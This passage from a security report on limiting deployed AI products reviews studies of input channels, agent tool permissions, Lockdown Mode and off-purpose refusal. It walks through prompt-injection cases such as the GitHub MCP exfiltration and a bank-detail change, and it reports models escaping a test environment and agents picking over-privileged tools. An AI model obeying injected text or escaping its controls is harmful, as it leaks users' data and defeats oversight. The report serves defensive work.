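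| Transcription before the model | Tone, accent and identity in the voice; sound crafted for the model's audio encoder | The words, including a spoken jailbreak; attacks on the recogniser | Users who need pronunciation, tone or several voices |
| Interface features off by default | Leaks through token probabilities and logit bias | Copying a model by training on its ordinary answers | Developers who have to ask for the feature, or do without |

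The cleanest way to close off unused image and audio inputs is a text-only endpoint, which the UK's implementation guide recommends to providers, because it has no image or audio encoder to attack. If a shop instead blocks images in its own app, it has to anticipate every way an image could reach the model. An uploaded document may contain images, and anyone who steals the shop's API key can send images directly to the provider. An operator running an open model can get the same protection as a text-only endpoint by leaving the encoder out.

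Neither measure stops typed attacks, which were the most harmful in Chen and colleagues' tests and, in Ford and colleagues' tests, succeeded about as often as attacks with pictures. The shop still needs other defenses against typed attacks and for languages it doesn't serve, such as a classifier gate, a separate model that inspects requests or answers. Closing images and sound protects the shop against combined attacks and undiscovered weaknesses in encoders. If no customer needs those inputs, the shop loses almost nothing by closing them.

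The harm from closing an input channel grows quickly once some customers need it. A photograph is the easiest way to show that a parcel arrived damaged, and speech may be the only practical input for someone who can't type. None of the attack studies measured how many legitimate requests closing a channel would block, so the shop would have to count these itself.

Transcribing speech before passing it to the model is a good compromise, but it is not a defence against jailbreaks. In Chen and colleagues' terms, a transcript reduces the divergence between speech and text to zero, so a text jailbreak that is read aloud and transcribed correctly works exactly as well as a typed one. Prompts that depend on formatting may work less well after transcription. The speech recogniser also adds some delay, and it is itself a neural network that attackers can target with crafted sound. Images are harder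 to convert to text. Developers have tried giving the model only a written description of an image, but He and colleagues note that words are rarely precise enough for ordinary visual tasks. Extracted text could be enough for a shop that only needs the order number from a photographed receipt, but not for one that needs to judge a crack in a screen.

Interface features allow finer choices, and Carlini and colleagues considered several. Removing logit bias stops their attack but also breaks tools that use it to keep a model's output in a required format. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens preserves some of those uses. Adding noise to the scores makes the model less useful, and limiting the number of biased queries per prompt requires tracking everyone's requests, which raises privacy problems. Forbidding customers to use logit bias and probabilities in the same request is the least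 disruptive option, but it makes the attack more expensive without preventing it.

Chen and Gong's remedy for the rounding leak requires even less of customers. The provider subtracts the highest score from all the scores before adding any bias, which discards the absolute values that the attack relies on. In their controlled tests, this removed every difference the attack could detect and did not change which tokens the model chose.

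## Unused tools and permissions

Closing an input channel limits what an attacker can send to the shop's chatbot, while removing tools limits what the attacker can make it do. Without tools, the chatbot can only produce text, but if the shop connects it to a mailbox, an order database and a payment service, it can also send email, change records and move money.

### How an injection uses a spare tool

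A language model produces text, and an ordinary program around it carries out actions such as opening a mailbox. Engineers call the model and this program together an *agent*. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. For each tool, the list gives a name, a short description and the arguments it needs, which are values such as an order number. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model gives an answer.

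Tool results are the weak point because they enter the same conversation as the user's request. Suppose one of the shop's staff asks an agent to summarise the morning's customer emails, which requires only a tool for reading email. One of the emails contains a prompt injection with instructions to forward recent orders to an outside address. If the agent also has a tool for sending email, the model may request that tool, and the program will run it because it is on the list. Without the sending tool, the worst outcome is a misleading summary.

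*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes the GitHub MCP attack, which security researchers demonstrated in 2025. GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in public and private repositories, and MCP (the Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for connecting models to outside services. An agent was reading a public repository's issues, which are reports that outsiders can post. One issue contained an instruction to copy data from the owner's private repositories into a public pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can read, and the agent followed it. The agent's access token, the digital key that GitHub checks, gave it access to every repository, although it didn't need access to the private ones to read public issues.

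Few such cases get a full public account. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, researchers have also hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft through the agents' connections to GitHub's automation service. All three companies paid the researchers a bounty, but none published an advisory.

### Excessive agency

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls this problem *excessive agency*. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as any weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause a damaging action, whatever made the model go wrong. The entry lists three root causes.

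- **Excessive functionality** means that the agent has tools its job does not need. A developer may want an agent to read documents but install an extension that can also delete them, or may try out a plugin during development and forget to remove it. Open-ended tools are a bad case, since a tool that runs any system command can do far more than one that only writes a file.
- **Excessive permissions** means that a tool's account on another system allows more than the job needs. A tool that only looks up orders may log in to the database with an account that can also change and delete them. Provision 2.6 of the UK Code, on least privilege, addresses this cause.
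- **Excessive autonomy** means that the agent can take serious actions, such as deleting a user's files, without anyone confirming them.

OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming mail through a plugin that can also send mail. A malicious email leads the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented the theft by using a plugin that only reads mail, logging in with read-only access, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message.

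OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its list on 2 September, in which excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. For this edition, OWASP checked the community's ranking against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, said that expert judgement matches the incident record most clearly on this risk.

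An operator can look for the first two causes with a simple audit. In LatticeFlow AI's *LLM Extension Least Privilege*, a commercial testing method, the operator describes the agent's tools and intended work, and a second model evaluates each tool. For example, a scheduling assistant fails if it has a tool that deletes calendar events, which its work doesn't require. It also fails if it has a tool that reads any employee's calendar when it only needs the current user's.

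### Counting the routes out

An agent can leak private data to an attacker when it has access to that data, reads outside text that may contain a prompt injection, and can send data out. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

Suppose the shop's staff agent has ten tools. Four read private data (orders, customer records, staff files and accounts), three bring in outside text (customer emails, web pages and product reviews), and three send data out (email, web forms and public replies to reviews). A leak needs one tool of each kind, so the number of possible combinations is

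4 × 3 × 3 = 36.

If the shop keeps two tools that read private data, one that brings in outside text and one that sends data out, 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 of the 36 routes remain. Removing six of its ten tools therefore eliminates 34 routes. The count falls quickly because it is the product of the number of tools of each kind, so removing every tool of any one kind brings it to zero.

Cutting the number of routes from 36 to two does not necessarily make a leak 18 times less likely, because the routes are not equally easy to use or attractive to attackers. If most injections arrive by customer email and the easiest way out is an email reply, the two remaining routes may account for nearly all the original risk. The routes also share a model, so an injection that works through one may well work through others. A model that never followed an injection would leak nothing through any of the 36. The count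 is still useful for deciding what to examine, since two routes are few enough to inspect one by one.

Real tools can also have more than one role. A tool that reads a mailbox gives the model both outside text and private data, so that tool and a way to send data out are enough to make a leak possible.

### Choosing tools before the agent reads anything

The simplest way to remove unneeded tools is to choose the tools for each task before the agent sees any text that an attacker could have written. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a *tool filter*. The model first receives only the user's request and the full list of tools, then picks those the task needs, and the program removes the rest. If the user asks for a summary of their emails, the agent keeps the tool for reading emails but loses the one for sending them, and an injection in an email can't restore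 the sending tool.

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank. It has 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the filter cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 57.7% to 7.5%. The filter did not seem to reduce how much work the agent completed, since under attack it finished 56% of its tasks with the filter and 50% without it.

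The filter worked well largely because many of the benchmark's tasks only required reading data, while the attacks required writing or sending something. It can't help when the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of cases. It also fails when nobody can know in advance which tools a task will need, as when a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list.

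Such open requests are also the most dangerous. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left to outside content. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, a fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request.

Coding agents have a similar problem, because the code and notes they read may come from strangers. *CapScope*, the system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), limits a coding agent's permissions before any text from the repository is available. If the agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's permissions must fall within the same limit.

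Removing unused tools is much safer than leaving them in place and trusting the model not to choose a more powerful tool than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries to reduce such choices with security instructions in the prompt and further training. These measures may prevent accidents, but unlike removing a tool, they protect against an attack only if the model still behaves well.

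### Permission rules for each task

A tool filter either keeps a tool or removes it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also restricts how the agent can use each tool. A Progent policy is a list of rules, such as one that allows Slack messages only to a particular person. A program compares each tool call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. The check does not use a language model, so persuasive wording in an email has no effect on it.

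A language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the work goes on. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the language model proposes rules for reading mail and sending Slack messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy allows Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but the call fails because no rule allows the agent to send email.

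The injection could also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether each proposed change would allow any call that the old policy did not. Changes that only narrow the policy take effect immediately, while those that widen it need approval, either from a person or through a setting the operator chose beforehand. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes widened the policy.

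In their main tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every widening of the policy, to imitate a careless user. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench, another collection of attacks on agents, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Most of the failures on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

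Permission rules are only as good as the software that enforces them. Alhindi cites an incident in July 2026 when OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the one program that was supposed to control their way out. To make the enforcing software smaller and easier to trust, Alhindi ran agents on seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines with computer-checked proofs of its main security properties. Each agent runs in its own compartment and can call a function only through a channel that the kernel has given it. (The prototype used a configuration that the proofs do not cover.)

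For the test, Alhindi gave each agent only the functions in AgentDojo's reference solution to its task. The model still saw the full list of functions, so any difference came from the kernel's refusals. Agents under attack attempted 2,095 calls to functions they had not been given, and the kernel refused them all.

| Limit, as tested on AgentDojo | Agent's model | Attack success rate, without and with the limit | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with the limit |
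|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, tested by Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, tested by Ma and colleagues with adaptive attacks | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 7.7% | 66.7% → 63.2% |
| Per-task functions, tested by Alhindi | GPT-4o-mini | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% |

The defences cannot be ranked from these results, because the tests used different attacks and different parts of the benchmark. Ma and colleagues' figures for Progent are useful mainly because they come from outside the project. Their attacks adapted to earlier failures but still did no better against Progent than a fixed attack, which succeeded 8.2% of the time. Both success rates are well above Shi and colleagues' 1.0%, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model.

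In Alhindi's test, the loss of ten percentage points in completed tasks was not statistically significant, but 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss of that size. Some tasks failed because the kernel blocked the model's request for a function the task didn't need.

The 7% attack success rate also depends on the model, which did not always follow the injection. To test the limits alone, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. The kernel stopped 181 of 248 attacks, and the other 67 (27%) went through using only functions that the user's task needed. A more persuasive injection could therefore raise the success rate well above 7%, though not above what those functions allow. These figures are also a best case, because an operator who has to grant functions without knowing the exact task would probably grant more of them.

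Permission rules blocked too much ordinary work on a harder benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026), which tests whether defences are practical for open-ended tasks on GitHub, in online shopping and in daily life. Ma and colleagues ran Progent on its 60 tasks with no attack under way. Without Progent, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 36.7%. With Progent, each completed at most four tasks (less than 7%). Attacks still rarely succeeded. On AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues had noticed that when a request didn't specify the action, Progent often allowed only tools that read data, which blocks the injection but may also block the user's task.

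Permission rules also help less with models that already resist injections. Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. The rules still matter for such a model because attackers can try repeatedly.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

The agent's own program enforces a tool filter, so a bug in that program may let a forbidden call through. A narrow credential adds a limit in the system that receives the call. The credential is the password, key or token which that system checks before it acts. If the shop's order database gives the agent a read-only account, the database will reject any request from the agent to change a price. OWASP recommends restricting credentials in this way. It also recommends that an agent working for one user log in as that user rather than through a shared account with access to everyone's files.

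Many online services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on a user's account without the user's password. An OAuth token carries *scopes*, each permitting a set of operations. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) compared the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude requested to connect to popular services with the smallest scopes that would support the advertised features. The table gives the number of operations each group of scopes permits.

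| Service | ChatGPT requested | ChatGPT needed | Claude requested | Claude needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | Not tested | Not tested |

Six of the nine connections requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connections offered only read features, but their tokens also allowed it to change and delete emails and events. The extra scope in Claude's file-storage connection was optional. The companies may have changed these settings since the study appeared in December 2025.

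MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes for each task. The agent submits a plan listing the operations it intends to use. MiniScope gives each scope a weight that rises with the number of operations it permits, then finds the set with the lowest total weight that covers the plan. It asks the user to grant any missing scopes and blocks calls outside the granted ones. The agent never holds the user's real credentials. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the lowest-weight set is always unique. If two sets tie, "least privilege" does not determine which to grant.

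Language models did this calculation less reliably. When Zhu and colleagues gave them the same plans and scopes, the commercial models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and the open models in 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to request time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. The evaluation did not measure an attack success rate, so MiniScope's effect on actual injections is unknown. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way of testing such systems, and recommends measuring wrongly blocked calls, user effort and delay as well as attacks prevented.

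Even the narrowest OAuth scope may be too broad for a task. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues observe that OAuth permits a whole kind of operation, such as making transfers, even though the user's task may imply only one action, such as sending $100 to Bob. They propose a system in which giving an agent a task authorises only the specific operations it implies.

A credential can also be limited in time. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan writes that companies usually give an agent every credential its role might need and leave them in place for every task. He argues for granting credentials task by task, because nobody can misuse one that the agent does not have. Published tests that isolate the effect of a short lifetime are hard to find. An injection can act within seconds of the agent reading it, so a token that expires after an hour would not stop that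 attack. The expiry would limit how long a thief could use a stolen token, and it would block an injection that waits for a later task.

### Switching whole features off: Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has given ChatGPT users a much blunter option, called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 13 February 2026) announced it as an optional setting for people who face unusual threats, such as executives and security teams. At first, only organisations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans could use it. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists what the setting changes.

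| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web and may not show images in ordinary answers; uploading and generating images still work |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users can't give it network access |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse; it can still use files that the user uploads |
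| Connected apps, personal and self-serve business accounts | No live access to outside services or changes to data where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps, managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing | No change |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change |

Most of these restrictions prevent ChatGPT from contacting an outside server. Even a request for a picture can carry stolen data, because its web address can contain text that the server's owner reads. Browsing stored pages sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. The block is also deterministic, meaning it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. In the shop's route count, Lockdown Mode is meant to bring the number of tools that send data out as close to zero as possible.

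It does little about the other two kinds of access. A stored web page or uploaded file can still contain an injection, and the model may follow it. OpenAI says this could cause a wrong answer, but the attacker should have no way to collect the user's data. Blocking the transfer of data to the attacker is sensible, since nobody can reliably keep injections out of everything a model reads. Willison wrote that the design "looks really good to me".

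OpenAI names three ways data could still escape: enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities, and undiscovered techniques. Apps are probably the largest gap for organisations, because the mode does not turn them all off in a managed workspace. OpenAI advises administrators against enabling any app they do not trust, or any action that changes data where an outsider might see the result. Reading through a trusted app carries less risk of sending data out, but it can still supply an attacker with data to steal. Personal users can also switch the mode off for a single chat, and The Next Web notes that it cannot run alongside Developer Mode.

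Neither the announcement nor the help page gives an attack success rate with Lockdown Mode on, or a count of the tasks that users lose. The missing attack rate matters less than it would for a probabilistic filter, because testers can check whether a blocked feature contacts the network. But that check can't show that OpenAI has found every way data could leave. The loss to users is easier to see, since anyone who relies on agent mode or deep research can't use it at all. OpenAI says that most users do not need the setting. For features that stay on, it has introduced an "Elevated Risk" label, which appears, for example, where developers give Codex internet access.

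### Where tool limits fail

Some attacks need only tools that read data. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent for a hotel recommendation when one hotel's listing contains an injected instruction to recommend it above all others. The agent makes only the tool calls it should, but the user still gets a corrupted answer.

Other attacks misuse tools that the task needs. Every attack that got past Alhindi's limits used only such tools. About half used the function for sending money, which the agent had so that it could pay a bill, and named the attacker as the recipient. A rule on the recipient, as in Progent, would stop this if the user had named the payee. But if the user only says "pay this bill", the agent takes the payee from the bill, which the attacker may have altered. Many developers don't have even a rule like Progent's. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*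 (2026) found that common agent frameworks let developers limit an agent's tools but do not, by default, authorise each call.

Two newer defences, CaMeL and ROPE, trace where each value came from and can block a payment if the account number came from an untrusted document. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. ROPE reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points on AgentDojo and avoided the large drops seen with the other effective defences on AgentDyn. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

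Permissions that are safe separately can be harmful together, especially when several agents share the work. Under Meta's Rule of Two, a single agent should be able to do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, access private data, and change or send something. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers, and each agent followed the rule. Only the email agent read messages from outside, and it could not pay anyone. But the agents passed text to one another, so an instruction in an email could reach agents that could see and act on private records.

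Alhindi tested this with an email that appeared to come from a real supplier and contained a note telling AI assistants to change the supplier's bank details. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and the agent changed the bank details 7 times. No money went to the attacker during the test, but the next payment to that supplier would have. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, the note never reached any agent. This fix works because the team needs only a few fixed fields, and it would not suit an agent that has to summarise what a customer wrote.

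An operator can look for such combinations before starting the agents, if the team's structure is fixed. Alhindi's check draws a graph of which agents can pass text to which others. It flags any agent that can change or send something if untrusted text and private data can both reach it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a similar check on permissions across a company's agents, to find those that need redesign or human approval. Agents that create other agents while they work are harder to check, because the graph keeps changing.

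Permissions also build up over time. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, a user who always chose "always allow" had to confirm only the first few requests before the agent held every permission. MCP recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more as they need them, but permissions still accumulate if nobody revokes them. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures the authority that agents keep after using it, therefore distinguishes approving each request correctly from keeping privileges low over an agent's lifetime. For example, the shop might rightly let its agent issue a refund on Monday, but an injection on Friday could use the same permission if nobody has revoked it.

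## Refusing requests outside the deployed purpose

The shop can block images and remove its chatbot's refund command, but the underlying model can still write Python. The remaining option is to make the chatbot refuse *out-of-scope requests*, meaning any request, harmful or harmless, outside the purpose for which the operator deployed it.

### What off-purpose use costs

In March 2026, developers noticed that Pepper, the chatbot that takes orders for the restaurant chain Chipotle, would also answer complex coding questions and write new programs. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that a developer named Maksim Soltan reverse-engineered the connection behind Pepper's chat window so that other software could use the model for free. Rob Dezendorf then connected the model to an open-source coding tool, published the result as ChipotlAI Max, and invited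 others to do the same to other companies' chatbots. Chipotle quickly changed its product to stop this.

The damage to Chipotle seems to have been small. One lawyer told Gizmodo that the activity was like taking too many free cheese samples at Costco, and a law professor thought it had not meaningfully affected Chipotle's costs. A small business that pays its provider by the token might notice the expense sooner.

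Other out-of-scope answers can embarrass a company or break a rule. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) cites a meal-planning tool that drew wide press coverage for suggesting toxic recipes when people entered toxic ingredients. Restricting the tool's topic might not have helped, since recipes are within a meal planner's purpose. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that should only answer questions about configuring a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even a correct answer could breach regulations or professional norms.

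The most serious case is dangerous help, such as working malicious code. An operator can tolerate many more failures to block requests for free Python lessons than for dangerous help. A restriction that stops 95% of out-of-scope requests would probably end most casual freeloading, but it wouldn't stop a persistent attacker who needs only one dangerous answer.

### Instructions in the system prompt

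The simplest restriction is a *system prompt*, text that the operator writes and the program places before every conversation. It specifies the model's job, which requests to answer and how to respond to the rest. The model processes this text in the same sequence as the customer's message, so whether the model follows it depends on the model's training and on how persuasive the message is.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow such instructions. They wrote detailed system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, with allowed topics, forbidden topics and sample refusals. Each assistant got 50 questions within its job and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. The researchers also had a language model rewrite each exam question to look like part of the assistant's job while keeping the same answer. The table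 shows some of the English results.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
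| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best commercial models of 2025 did well, and newer ones may do better, but most open models did not do well. Mistral and GPT-4o mini refused more of the disguised questions than most models did, but they also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. Oddly, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused disguised questions ten times as often as plain ones. It may not have classified plain exam questions as harmful.

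Answering one off-topic question made the models more likely to answer others. In a second test, the researchers took a disguised question that a human-resources assistant had already answered, then asked more off-topic questions in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Mistral still refused nearly all the plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%.

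Lei and colleagues found a simple partial remedy: adding a reminder after every customer message that tells the model to go back to the system prompt. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions and still accepted 98.3% of legitimate ones. But it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject 43% of legitimate questions, up from 3%. Mistral accepted slightly more legitimate questions in English, but its acceptance rate in Hindi fell from 67% to 19%. An operator would have to test the reminder on its own model, in every language its customers use.

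### Training a model to refuse

An operator who can train the model has more options. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), a study done at IBM, compares several of them.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the operator pairs in-scope requests with good answers and out-of-scope requests with a fixed refusal, then trains the model until it tends to reproduce these responses. The IBM team used "I cannot answer that." as the refusal. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) gives the model two answers to each request and trains it to prefer one, which is the refusal when the request is out of scope.

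*Circuit breakers*, which other researchers had designed for harmful requests, work on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. On in-scope requests, training keeps the activations as close as possible to those of the original model. On out-of-scope requests, it pushes the cosine of the angle between old and new activations down to zero, so that the new ones point in an unrelated direction. The model then can't continue normally and produces nonsense. In one sample, it repeated "words" and "TV" over and over. An operator would need software to catch such output and show the customer a proper refusal.

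A *probe* is a small classifier that allows or blocks a request based on the activations from every layer of the model. It leaves the model unchanged.

Yunis and colleagues used three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Mistral-7B, Granite-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, summarising, detecting toxic language, continuing dialogues and working out what a described function would return. Training normally used 2,048 in-scope and 2,048 out-of-scope requests. The table gives results for Mistral-7B. The first figure in each cell is for a model allowed to do six kinds of text task, and the second is for one allowed only maths and program execution.

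| Method | In-scope requests wrongly refused | Out-of-scope requests refused, kinds used in training | Out-of-scope requests refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% / 16% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 1% / 0% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% |
| DPO | 1% / 1% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% / 26% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 64% |
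| Probe | 19% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% |

The last column matters most to a shop, which can't foresee everything customers will ask. Fine-tuning almost never refused a legitimate request and improved the model's scores on its permitted tasks, but it let through about half or more of the unfamiliar out-of-scope requests. Circuit breakers and the probe stopped far more of them. Circuit breakers wrongly refused requests as often as the system prompt did, because the method preserves the model's behaviour on in-scope requests, including its mistakes.

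Fine-tuning is weak partly because the refusal examples lack variety. The model allowed to do text tasks was trained on refusals for only two kinds of request, and it refused 28% of requests of new kinds. The other model was trained on refusals for six kinds and refused 52%. This comparison is rough because the two models also had different jobs, but a more controlled test supported the same conclusion. With sentiment analysis as the only permitted task, Yunis and colleagues added more kinds of refusal example while keeping the total number the same. Fine-tuning became much stronger, and circuit breakers no longer outperformed it. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked with as few as 128.

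This is encouraging for a shop, because varied off-topic questions are easy to collect. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe, and trying circuit breakers when varied examples are hard to find. Circuit breakers are difficult to tune, and small changes in the number of training steps can cause large swings in performance.

They also attacked the restricted Mistral models with seven kinds of jailbreak that require only access to the text box. The system prompt and simple fine-tuning performed poorly. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, though the probe also tended to refuse legitimate requests, and no method came close to stopping all the attacks. One attack, which encoded the request, got past every method but mostly produced generic or garbled answers. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have greatly overstated that attack's usefulness.

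### Steering the activations

*Activation steering* changes a model's activations while it runs, but not its weights. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to restrict models that answer questions about pictures. Their method has four main steps.

1. They run out-of-scope questions through the model twice, once as they are and once with the start of a refusal, such as "Sorry," attached.
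2. They average the activations for each version and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction that corresponds to refusing.
3. They train a small extra network to push activations in this direction for out-of-scope questions and leave them unchanged for in-scope ones. A gate inside the network learns to stay closed for in-scope questions.
4. When a customer asks something, the extra network adjusts the activations at chosen layers, and the main model produces its answer from them.

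A further part of the training keeps the refusal signal responsive to the picture as well as the words.

Yang and colleagues tested this on four open models with school and university exam questions, allowing one subject at a time. They used 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope questions for training and another 200 of each for testing. Human raters counted the refusals.

| Method | Out-of-scope questions refused | In-scope questions wrongly refused |
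|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0–28.5% | 0–35% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.5–100% | 0–46.5% |
| Steering with a gate | 79.5–99.5% | 0–10.5% |

Steering was the most consistent method, and it refused at most 0.5% of in-scope questions in the easier of the two exam collections. It depended heavily on the part of training that keeps the average adjustments for in-scope and out-of-scope questions at right angles to each other. Without that part, one model refused between 80.5% and 100% of in-scope questions.

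Lei and colleagues got much weaker results from a simpler kind of steering on text models. With it, a bank assistant built on Ministral 8B refused 6% of disguised questions, up from zero. A medical scheduler built on the same model refused 39%, also up from zero, but accepted fewer legitimate questions. Their version had no gate, and the disguised questions were harder than openly off-topic exam questions, so the two studies don't contradict each other. They suggest that steering still needs testing against people who hide what they want.

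### Classifier gates

When a shop uses a classifier gate, the shop's program sends each customer's message to the gate first, and the gate returns a label or a score. If the score is above a threshold, the program blocks the message or sends it elsewhere. Otherwise the chatbot answers, and a second gate may check the answer before the customer sees it. Lowering the threshold catches more out-of-scope requests but also blocks more legitimate ones.

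*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a working example at the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, where an assistant helps scientists submit new structures. Before the assistant searches the documentation, a quick call to a language model labels the message on-topic or off-topic, which also avoids pointless searches. As a second check, the system prompt instructs the model to say when the documents don't answer the question and to direct the user to the support team. A false refusal does much less harm when the user is sent to a person who can help.

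Even an accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than out-of-scope ones, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose a shop receives 100,000 requests, of which 2% are out of scope. If its filter catches 95% of these and wrongly refuses 3% of the rest, it blocks 1,900 out-of-scope requests and 2,940 legitimate ones.

| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 |
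| Legitimate | 98,000 | 2,940 | 95,060 |

About 61% of the blocked requests are legitimate. To block fewer legitimate requests than out-of-scope ones, the shop would need a false refusal rate below about 1.9%. Refusing 2,940 legitimate requests is hard to justify if the gate only stops 1,900 free homework answers, but it might be acceptable if many of the out-of-scope requests sought dangerous help. If out-of-scope users learn to disguise their requests, the gate may catch far fewer than 1,900 of them and still refuse the 2,940 legitimate ones.

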